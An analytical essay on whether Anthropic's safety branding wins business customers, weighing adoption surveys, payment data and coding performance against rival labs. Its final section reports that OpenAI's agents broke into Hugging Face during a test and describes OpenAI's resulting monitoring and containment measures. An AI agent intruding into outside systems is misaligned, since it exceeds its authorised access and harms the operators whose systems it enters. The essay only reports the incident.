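# Safety as a Brand: Whether It Pays for Frontier AI Labs

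## What safety positioning is and how to test whether it pays

Safety positioning means presenting a company as more careful about AI's dangers than its rivals. Among frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, Anthropic has staked the most on it. Anthropic makes the Claude models and earns most of its revenue from business customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling stock to the public. This positioning may win Anthropic business, lose it business, or make no difference compared with the quality of its products. The answer matters beyond Anthropic because, if carefulness is profitable, rivals have a financial reason to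 copy it.

### The founding and the "race to the top"

Seven employees left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research and now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, now its president. Their explanations differ in emphasis. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei said the group had seen early that models would keep improving with more data and computation, concluded that such a technology had to be built well, and did not think OpenAI's leadership took that seriously. Daniela Amodei told a Stanford audience, in a talk that McDowell (2026) introduced, that the founders were "running towards something" more than away from something. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for *Inside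 Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and some said personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also played a role. The founding story is now part of Anthropic's brand, so the less flattering account matters too.

Anthropic has given two reasons for building a technology it considers potentially dangerous. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, since many of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. More recently, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' character, describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs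 at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument depends heavily on powerful AI coming regardless. A lab that joins a race may also speed it up, and Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, when it wrote that it had to avoid hastening the deployment of dangerous technology through its own safety research.

The bet also requires that one careful company can change how the others behave. Anthropic calls this the "race to the top". Fortune (2025) summarised Dario Amodei's view of it as companies competing to build safer systems rather than to release products as fast as possible. In this argument, Anthropic sells good models, and the revenue pays for frontier research. Being at the frontier helps it attract researchers and be heard by legislators. Rivals see that its safety practices are compatible with success, and they adopt them. Askell and colleagues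 accordingly treat commercial success as central to the mission, partly because it gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic's statement of its values, goes further, saying of safety that "the market agrees".

As evidence, Dario Amodei said at the Council that Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of safeguards that tighten as models grow more capable, and that the other companies followed within months. In *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's founding thesis, Dubach (2026) accepts that the later frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble Anthropic's policy but doubts that it led to them. All three labs faced similar regulatory pressure and might have written similar documents anyway.

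Another gap in the argument is that a rival may adopt a safety practice because regulators or its own staff come to expect it, even if no customer cares. For market pressure to spread safety practices, customers have to reward safety, and rivals have to recognize that safety was what customers rewarded. A rival that thinks customers chose Anthropic for its models' coding ability will work on its own models' coding instead.

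### The instruments

Anthropic's identity rests on a handful of legal arrangements and publishing habits:

- Public benefit corporation (PBC): Delaware law obliges the directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.
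- Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT): trustees with no financial stake hold a special class of stock that generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, though the founders control 50.1% of the vote on other stockholder matters.
- Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP): Anthropic measures what its models can do and ties stricter security and release rules to higher levels of danger, under a policy it has since revised.
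- System cards: with each model Anthropic publishes a report on its abilities, tests and risks, including the ways its behaviour departs from what the company intended.
- Published safety research: Anthropic gives away work such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, so that rivals can use it, and generally keeps to itself the research that makes models more capable.
- Executives' essays: Dario Amodei issues long warnings and policy proposals under his own name. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he gave the outlet his 38-page essay on AI's dangers before publication, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving tree Treebeard.

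### Four accounts of the same company

Anthropic's executives say that safety sells. Daniela Amodei argued in the Stanford talk that businesses are risk-averse and nobody asks for a model that hallucinates more (states falsehoods as fact), so "it's actually really good for business to be safe." But she added that models now improve so quickly that safety work causes delays, and that Anthropic had recently held back a powerful new model that its customers wanted. Some support comes from outside the company. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile (Kahn, 2025), quoted a Salesforce executive whose customers, especially in finance and health care, had pressed for closer ties with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. But "safety" here means something close to reliability. A bank that wants accurate answers and no leaked records is not necessarily paying for a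 lower risk of catastrophe, and it might be just as happy to buy from an equally reliable company that never mentioned catastrophe.

The same profile contains the best case for the view that capability sells and safety is incidental. Kahn wrote that Claude was winning business customers "largely because it performs better than rivals at tasks businesses care about", especially coding. Figma, a design-software company, had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps because the code was better. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Claude after finding that it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Kahn gives no safety reason for either decision. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise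 customers. A company with no interest in existential risk could have made the same choice.

Other critics question Anthropic's motives. Michael Froman, the Council's president, suggested to Dario Amodei in an interview that a cynic would call the mission "all marketing". Kahn reports a harsher charge from David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser, that Anthropic plays up threats to win public support for rules it is best placed to meet. This is a charge of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve a company it is meant to restrain. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said Anthropic believes AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that "an outrageous lie". Huang has a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic wants limits on the export of chips like his to China. Evidence that Anthropic is sincere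 would not settle the matter, because a company can believe its own warnings and still profit from the rules they produce.

The fourth account, that Anthropic's conduct falls short of its brand, comes mostly from people who share the company's fears. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its stock began trading. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the labs, read the company's filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that the company played down to investors both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In Nolan's article, Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the company remains true to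 its vision.

These accounts are more compatible than their proponents tend to admit. Anthropic could sell Claude to a hospital because of its security and to a software firm because of its coding ability, while also lobbying for rules that benefit the company and releasing a model sooner than its safety researchers would like. The accounts conflict mainly over revenue, because sales that Anthropic would have made anyway on Claude's coding ability can't be credited to the safety brand.

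### Cheap talk and costly signals

Any lab can say that it cares about safety. Economists call such a claim cheap talk because it costs nothing to make, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that shows a company is sincere because an insincere company would find it too expensive.

Suppose two labs look alike from outside, but one intends to hold back dangerous models and the other intends to release whatever sells. Each can make a binding promise to hold dangerous models back. The promise costs the honest lab 2, because it rules out little that the lab had planned to do, and costs the dishonest lab 10 in lost sales. Being believed is worth 5 to either lab. The honest lab makes the promise because it gains 5 − 2 = 3. The dishonest lab doesn't make the promise because it would end up with 5 − 10 = −5. A customer who sees the promise can therefore trust it without knowing the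 character of the people who made it.

The signal works only if the reward for being believed lies between the two labs' costs of promising. If nobody can enforce the promise, the dishonest lab can make and break it at almost no cost, so both labs promise. If being believed becomes worth 12, the dishonest lab gains 2 by promising even at full cost, and the signal fails again. This is a problem for a successful brand, because the more customers and investors will pay for trust, the more a promise has to cost before it proves anything. Spending heavily also doesn't prove honesty if it costs both labs about the same, as an advertising campaign does.

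When Froman asked for specifics, Dario Amodei gave examples of roughly this kind. Anthropic held back the first Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". This fits Anthropic's March 2023 statement that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of release. But the strength of such a signal depends on how much the sender expected to lose, and in 2022 few people foresaw ChatGPT's success. Amodei also pointed to interpretability research, which Anthropic funded for about four years with no apparent commercial value. That is harder to explain as marketing, though the work may have helped with hiring.

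Dubach adds a third example. In November 2023, just after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the top job or a merger, and he declined both. Dubach reads this as the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to show his credibility. It may have been, but the board had just shown how insecure the job was, and Amodei already ran his own company, so someone indifferent to safety might also have declined.

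### Why attribution is hard

According to Dubach, Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024, and reached an annual rate of about $10 billion by late 2025. Much else about the company changed over the same period. It launched Claude Code, its tool for software developers, in February 2025. Amazon committed $8 billion and built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, where existing customers could easily use it. Kahn reports that the staff grew from fewer than 200 in late 2023 to about 2,300, including many new salespeople. Anthropic grew despite charging considerably more than its rivals, and Kahn thought customers paid the extra for accuracy on essential tasks.

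Anthropic already had its safety brand in 2021, so the brand alone cannot explain a tenfold jump in 2025. It may, however, have put Anthropic on the shortlists of buyers who then chose Claude for its coding.

Safety and quality also overlap. Anthropic developed constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles, as safety research. Kahn credits it with some of Claude's resistance to users who try to push it past its limits. A customer who buys Claude for that resistance is buying both a safety technique and a better product, so no survey question will separate the two.

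The best evidence comes from periods when only one factor changes, and these are rare. In the third quarter of 2026, several changed at once. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered slow by the company's standards and linked to its models slipping relative to rivals'. This supports capability as the explanation, but Mowshowitz also mentions data-retention problems with one model and a possible seasonal lull. The brand was changing too, as Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world that September.

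With evidence this tangled, it helps to put the same questions to every episode:

1. What did the company say or do? A binding restriction and an essay are different acts, even when they express the same concern.
2. What did it cost? The relevant figure is what the company expected to lose when it decided, in revenue, delay or political favour, compared with what a less sincere company would have lost by doing the same.
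3. What followed, in numbers? Sales, downloads, job acceptances and share prices can all serve, provided there is a figure from before the event as well as after it.
4. What else could explain the result? A new model, a price cut or a distribution deal in the same months may account for it, and so may growth across the whole market. If a rival that says little about safety grew just as fast over the same period, the brand has not earned the credit.

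## Anthropic's growth among business customers, 2023 to 2026

Sales to businesses are the largest gain anyone could credit to Anthropic's safety brand. *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and together they supplied 74% of revenue.

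Revenue alone can't show whether Anthropic was gaining on its rivals, because businesses were spending more on AI everywhere. To measure that, analysts use adoption share, the percentage of businesses in a sample that pay a vendor anything, and spend share, the percentage of all money spent in a market that goes to that vendor. A law firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a bank with a $20 million contract in adoption share, but has almost no effect on spend share. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, estimated that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so the two measures can differ widely.

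### Three ways of counting

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, has published estimates since 2023. Its annual report *2024* (Menlo Ventures, 2024) draws on a survey of 600 IT decision-makers at US companies with at least 50 employees. For a mid-year update, the firm surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups or very large companies that were building AI applications (Menlo Ventures, 2025). For the next annual report, *2025*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 decision-makers at US enterprises that already used AI tools.

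| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | What Menlo said it was measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | Market share |
| Autumn 2024 | 24% | 34% | Market share |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | Usage, explicitly not spend |
| November 2025 | 40% | 27% | Estimated spend |

The rows don't form a single series. Menlo's 2024 report didn't specify whether market share meant money or use, and Tully and colleagues later described the same 12% and 24% as shares of spend. Their 40% is an estimate of spend from usage. Respondents reported what proportion of their AI work ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications and compared the results with published financial figures where available. If Claude costs more per task than competing models, this method could understate Anthropic's share of spend. The sample also changed each time, so some of the eight-point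 rise in the second half of 2025 may come from differences in the respondents and the question they were asked.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, found the opposite order at almost the same time. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at Global 2000 companies, each with at least $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. Its models were in live use, rather than testing, at 78% of the companies, and Anthropic's at 44%. The executives expected little change in 2026, projecting 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Wang and colleagues disclosed their firm's investment in OpenAI and warned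 that the respondents were not a random sample. They also cited the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, of which around 85% had adopted OpenAI and 55% Anthropic.

Each venture firm found that a company it had invested in was leading. Both could be right about the companies they surveyed. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups and focused on very large companies, many of which had adopted OpenAI's models early and kept them because they worked well enough. Menlo's weighting included applications built by startups. OpenAI may well have led among the biggest corporations that winter while Anthropic led among companies building software on top of models. But each firm's choice of sample happened to suit its portfolio, which is a good reason to look at payment records.

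Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes an AI Index that counts card and invoice payments by more than 70,000 US businesses, so it doesn't depend on survey answers. Ramp gets publicity from the index and uses its posts to advertise its other spending reports. But businesses that choose Ramp are not a cross-section of the economy, and a company that buys Claude through its Amazon cloud account may appear to be a customer of Amazon only.

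VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put Anthropic's share of business adoption at less than 1% in mid-2023. It reached 7% in March 2025 and 14.3% that October, when OpenAI stood at 35.8%, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Growth was fastest in spring 2026, when Anthropic gained 6.3 points in March alone and overtook OpenAI in April with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

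Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* put Anthropic at 41% and OpenAI at 39.5% in May. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for April, because Ramp changed its method in June 2026 to capture more enterprise spending. Ramp reported that Anthropic had risen 2.5 points over the month and OpenAI had slipped 0.1. Subtracting those changes gives revised April figures of about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so under the new method Anthropic was about a point behind in April and passed OpenAI in May. The difference is trivial commercially, but it shows how much a two-point lead depends on who measures it and how.

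Since then the gap has widened slowly. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put Anthropic at 42.4% in June. In October Anthropic had 44.8%, when Kharazian put OpenAI at 40.6% and noted that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was growing faster than either. But business spending on tokens, the small units of text by which labs charge, rose more for OpenAI that month, by 2.1% from September compared with 0.5% for Anthropic.

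### What "winning" meant

Anthropic's adoption share rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in January 2026, and Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, checked whether customers were leaving OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that about 4% of customers cancelled each month at both companies, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Most of Anthropic's new customers were adding a second supplier. These figures imply that about 4% of businesses in the sample paid Anthropic but not OpenAI, while about 20% paid OpenAI but not Anthropic.

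The matching cancellation rates at Anthropic and OpenAI are also evidence against strong customer loyalty. If businesses had been unusually attached to Anthropic because they trusted it, its cancellation rate should have been lower than OpenAI's. A loss of 4% a month, if it continued, would remove about 39% of a group of customers within a year.

By February, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI services for the first time, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. That reversed the pattern of 2025. First-time buyers have no contract or habits holding them to a provider, so their choices show current preferences better than total customer numbers do. They are also a shrinking group, since 47.6% of Ramp's businesses already paid for AI that month.

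In January, Kharazian wondered whether businesses were trying Anthropic as a second supplier and would eventually settle on one, but in October many were still paying both Anthropic and OpenAI. That month, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI from any vendor, while the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of businesses must have been paying both, which is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers. In January, 16% of businesses paid both, as measured by the older method.

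Most of Anthropic's revenue seems to have come from customers it already had. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at roughly 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same months of 2025. The periods may not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that expansion within existing accounts supplied around two-thirds of revenue. When it raised money in February 2026, Anthropic similarly said that businesses which started with one use of Claude went on to others. Any explanation of Anthropic's growth therefore has to account for why customers used so much more of the product after signing up. A reputation for care could help win a first contract, but it is harder to see how it would cause that increase.

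### The case for coding

The first big rise in Menlo's figures coincided with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when Anthropic's safety brand was already three years old. Menlo wrote that Anthropic's share doubled that year as some enterprises switched from OpenAI's GPT-4 once the new model became the best available.

Menlo's later reports give the same account in more detail. Coding tools such as Cursor let developers choose which company's model to use, so developers could adopt Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out, and they then began using the tools at work. Anthropic followed with stronger coding models and with Claude Code. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 42% by mid-2025, and Tully and colleagues put it at 54% by the end of the year, against 21% for OpenAI. They also found that Anthropic had led the rankings for coding ability almost continuously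 for eighteen months. Spending on AI coding products had grown from $550 million to $4.0 billion in a year.

Wang and colleagues, whose firm backed the competitor, reached a compatible conclusion. Among the large companies they studied, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and executives attributed this to rapid improvement in its models since the second half of 2024. Coding, which uses many tokens, also accounted for a large part of Anthropic's gain in customer spending. Ramp's payment records show a similar pattern across the market. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

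Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on new models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reported from the filing that more than 80% of current revenue came from models no more than six months old. This shows that customers want the best model Anthropic sells, but not whether they would switch to another supplier for a better one. Even if every customer had chosen Anthropic out of trust, the figure could be this high if they upgraded whenever it released a better model. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had upgraded with the same supplier, and only 11% had changed supplier.

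The slow third quarter of 2026 is a partial test of that, and the brand did not protect Anthropic from a slowdown. Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked three successive versions of Opus, then Anthropic's main high-end line, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) described adoption of Anthropic's Fable 5 as mediocre. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Sacra. Anthropic estimated that price cuts had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but adding that back would raise growth only to about 52%.

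Anthropic still added more than $5 billion to its quarterly revenue, and its adoption share edged up in August. Its reputation may have kept some customers through the weak period, and so may the work of changing suppliers, which PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) considers the company's real protection. According to that analysis, Claude Code has become part of the systems customers use to test and release software, and replacing the underlying model does not undo that. PitchBook also saw a danger in Anthropic's dependence on coding, since a plateau there would narrow its revenue before it had diversified.

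### How much of the lead comes from coding

Menlo's late-2025 shares make it possible to estimate how Anthropic was doing outside coding. Let *c* be the fraction of enterprise spending on models that goes to coding. Anthropic's overall share of 40% is then an average of its 54% share in coding and its unknown share *A* of everything else, weighted by the size of each part:

0.40 = 0.54*c* + *A*(1 − *c*)

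OpenAI's overall share of 27% breaks down the same way, with 21% in coding and an unknown share *O* elsewhere:

0.27 = 0.21*c* + *O*(1 − *c*)

Solving for the two unknowns gives *A* = (0.40 − 0.54*c*) / (1 − *c*) and *O* = (0.27 − 0.21*c*) / (1 − *c*). Anthropic leads outside coding when *A* > *O*, which requires 0.40 − 0.54*c* > 0.27 − 0.21*c*. That simplifies to 0.13 > 0.33*c*, so *c* must be below about 0.39.

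| Coding as a fraction of spend (*c*) | Anthropic's share outside coding | OpenAI's share outside coding | Points of Anthropic's overall lead that come from coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 36.5% | 28.5% | 6.6 |
| 0.30 | 34.0% | 29.6% | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 31.0% | 30.8% | 12.9 |
| 0.50 | 26.0% | 33.0% | 16.5 |
| 0.60 | 19.0% | 36.0% | 19.8 |

The last column shows how many points coding contributes to Anthropic's total lead of 13. Where that figure is above 13, Anthropic is behind in everything else combined.

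Nobody has published the right value of *c*. Menlo's own figures include $4.0 billion for coding applications and $12.5 billion for access to models, a ratio of 0.32. But a company that pays for a coding application is buying software as well as the model inside it, so the $4.0 billion is not simply part of the $12.5 billion. Kharazian's 72% for engineering teams is much higher, but it comes from other businesses almost a year later, and engineers buy AI for purposes besides writing code. A *c* of 0.72 would also mean that Anthropic had only 4% of spending outside coding, which is hard to reconcile with the lead in data analysis that Wang and colleagues found. The true value for late 2025 is probably between 0.32 and 0.72. That range includes 0.39, so the available figures don't settle who was ahead outside coding.

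The calculation also assumes that Menlo's two sets of shares cover the same customers, products and spending. Menlo doesn't say that they do. Its mid-2025 estimate of the market's size left out revenue from Claude Code and from Claude for Work, Anthropic's product for office staff, even though Menlo credited Claude Code with helping to strengthen Anthropic's lead. If the 54% includes Claude Code subscriptions and the 40% does not, the 0.39 threshold is invalid.

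With those cautions, coding accounts for at least half of Anthropic's lead over most of the plausible range for coding's share of spending. It accounts for half when that share is a fifth, and for more as the share rises. The rest of the lead does not measure the effect of the safety brand, because customers can choose Claude for its quality in other work, and trust can help to sell it for coding.

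### Security, safety and governance

The best-known figure suggesting that a reputation for safety wins customers comes from Menlo's 2024 survey. Organizations most often named "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). Supporters of the view that safety sells can cite both this ranking and the doubling of Anthropic's share that year.

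The order of these four reasons is uncertain, though. Respondents could give several reasons, and with 600 people in the survey, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, or more if only the companies that had switched answered the question. The question also covered moves to any new model, so a company that left Anthropic for Google over security would have added to the 46%. Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's gains to the quality of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the sentence before it listed these reasons.

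Such answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the same survey, only 1% of respondents mentioned price when asked what mattered in choosing AI applications, as opposed to the models beneath them. Menlo concluded from its mid-2025 survey of people building AI applications that they switched for performance, not price. A compliance officer and a programmer at the same company might also honestly give different reasons for its decision to buy Claude.

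The 46% who ticked "security and safety" may have meant reliability and data protection, not a lower risk of catastrophe. IT managers in Menlo's survey gave data privacy (21%) and hallucinations (15%) among their reasons for failed AI projects, which fits that reading. Because the label combined security with safety, it is unclear how many buyers cared about anything more. Neither Menlo nor Andreessen Horowitz reported asking buyers whether a supplier's work on catastrophic risk had influenced them.

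Trust also helps companies that make no special claim to safety. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the large companies they studied preferred established suppliers' products where they existed, citing trust, easy integration and simple purchasing. Microsoft benefited most. About 80% of the companies were comfortable dealing directly with AI labs for hosting, up from about 40% in March 2024, and the researchers said trust had risen for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A general rise in trust can expand the market, but it does not give Anthropic an advantage.

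*Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage* (Pink), from the polling company Morning Consult, gives more specific evidence of Anthropic's reputation. It compared eight brands by the needs that buyers associated with them. The scores show whether buyers linked a brand to a need more or less often than its general prominence would predict. Among technology buyers, Anthropic scored +6 for governed innovation, roughly the ability to adopt new tools under proper controls. Among business buyers, it scored +6 for governance that can withstand an audit and +3 for reliability. Google and OpenAI did poorly on governance. Anthropic's highest score, +11, was for "stakeholder alignment", which here means getting colleagues to agree on how to adopt AI.

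This is the strongest sign that Anthropic's careful image reaches buyers in a way that helps them choose a supplier. A regulated company may well shortlist such a supplier. But the brand did badly where its publicity suggests it should do best. On "Trustworthy AI", the need that brought the most buyers into the market, Anthropic scored +1 among technology buyers and −1 among business buyers. It scored −5 and −7 on delivering measurable value. More than 40% of buyers did not think of Anthropic for any business purpose, and it came to mind less often than any of the other seven brands.

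Pink concluded that Anthropic needed to turn respect into purchases, advice that serves the interests of a company selling brand research. The article gives no sample size, and its scores cannot show whether Anthropic's reputation came before or after use. Technology buyers who had used Anthropic linked it to 9.1 of 18 business needs on average, compared with 8.1 among all technology buyers who knew it. Some of its reputation for governance may therefore come from people who bought Claude for another reason and then found that it satisfied their auditors.

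### The identity argument

Kharazian offered a different reputational explanation for the surge of early 2026. Kharazian thought Claude Code and OpenAI's rival tool, Codex, were roughly comparable, though Codex was cheaper and arguably better on some benchmarks. Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that it limited usage on every plan, including those for paying businesses. Demand for Claude kept growing even though companies tend to buy the cheaper of two products that perform about equally. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", and compared choosing Claude to having the right colour of message bubble on an iPhone. Kharazian's examples were the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz, who both announced that they had started using Claude after a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department.

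Anthropic's wins in 70% of first-time contests give this argument some weight, because new buyers were not locked into Claude Code and switching costs cannot explain their choice. Adoption also rose another 3.8 points in April, a month in which Kharazian noted frequent outages, usage limits and complaints that Claude had got worse, so something besides the immediate quality of the service was bringing customers in.

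That something could still have been coding ability. Benchmarks capture only part of what programmers value, as Tully and colleagues pointed out, so a tie on benchmarks is weak evidence that two tools are equally good. The timing also fits a product explanation. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, Kharazian wrote that adoption was flat in November 2025 because the effect of earlier advances was fading, and that technological gains were one of two changes that could make it rise again. Late that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which Tully and colleagues said set a new high in code generation. Anthropic's adoption share rose from 14.3% in October 2025 to 19.5% in January 2026 and 24.4% in February. The Defense Department backlash may have added to the later part of that rise, but adoption had already doubled between March and October 2025, long before the backlash.

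The types of business where Anthropic was strong are also evidence against celebrity endorsements as the reason for its growth. In March 2026, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, Anthropic led OpenAI by 66% to 59% among businesses funded by venture capital. It also led in software and information, finance, and professional services, the three sectors that used AI most. OpenAI led in every other sector, presumably including health care, where concern about privacy and audits should have favoured Anthropic if governance decided sales. In Kharazian's account, Claude spread first through engineers and the resident AI enthusiast at each company, who adopted it early and persuaded others.

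Kharazian also did not treat identity as lasting protection, and by May was warning that companies trying to cut costs might leave for cheaper models, that Codex did the same tasks for less, and that switching took very little effort. PitchBook considers switching harder. If it is right, that difficulty explains some of what Kharazian attributed to taste. By late summer, some businesses were steering staff towards cheaper models from both labs. Sacra reports that one customer, the contract-review software maker Spellbook, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

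Even if Kharazian is right about identity, a company can be fashionable without being trusted. Someone who chose Claude to protest a military contract was responding to Anthropic's public stance, which is part of its safety positioning. A startup that chose Claude because engineers its founders admired used it was responding mostly to Claude's reputation for writing good code.

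## How rival labs present themselves, and SpaceXAI's growth without a safety brand

If a reputation for safety wins business customers, labs without one should struggle to attract them. This is hard to test because nearly every frontier lab makes some claim about safety, and OpenAI was making one before Anthropic existed. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, comes closest to lacking a safety brand, and in October 2026 it was adding business customers faster than OpenAI or Anthropic.

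### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), its founders thought a non-profit was the most trustworthy kind of organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human or superhuman abilities), and saw Google as the untrustworthy alternative. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman as saying in 2017, "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders." Anthropic's founders made a similar case against OpenAI a few years later.

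As its models improved, OpenAI changed its account of what safety required. Altman and his colleagues decided it was best to release the technology widely and quickly, so that the public could adjust to it and find its flaws. Wide use exposes problems that no laboratory would find, but this approach only suits problems that society can survive. It also served OpenAI's commercial interests. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost enterprise market share that year, though Menlo Ventures attributed the shift to a better Claude model.

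By 2026 OpenAI was presenting wide access as a form of safety. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) contrasts a future in which a few hold power with one that gives most people more capability and agency. Elsewhere OpenAI called the safer future "one where power is broadly distributed", which implies that a lab adds to the danger by keeping its best models to itself.

OpenAI's emphasis shifted again that summer, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and that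 monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

The pause was expensive, but that alone isn't good evidence of sincerity, because a company indifferent to catastrophe might also stop to repair its systems after a break-in, just to avoid another. OpenAI also had evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, already required safeguards during development at that level. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders decided whether to accept safety advisers' recommendations, with a board committee overseeing them. Fortune (2025) reported that this committee, a four-person panel under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could halt a release.

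Anthropic's response was awkward for a company that markets itself as cautious. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. It may have been right, since a lab with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But a customer comparing the two companies that week would have seen OpenAI make the sacrifice and Anthropic explain why it did not need to. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping, and that all the frontier companies had settled on the milder word "pacing".

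OpenAI published several more safety documents that autumn. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star", so it had not promised to meet it. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

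Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, stops work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

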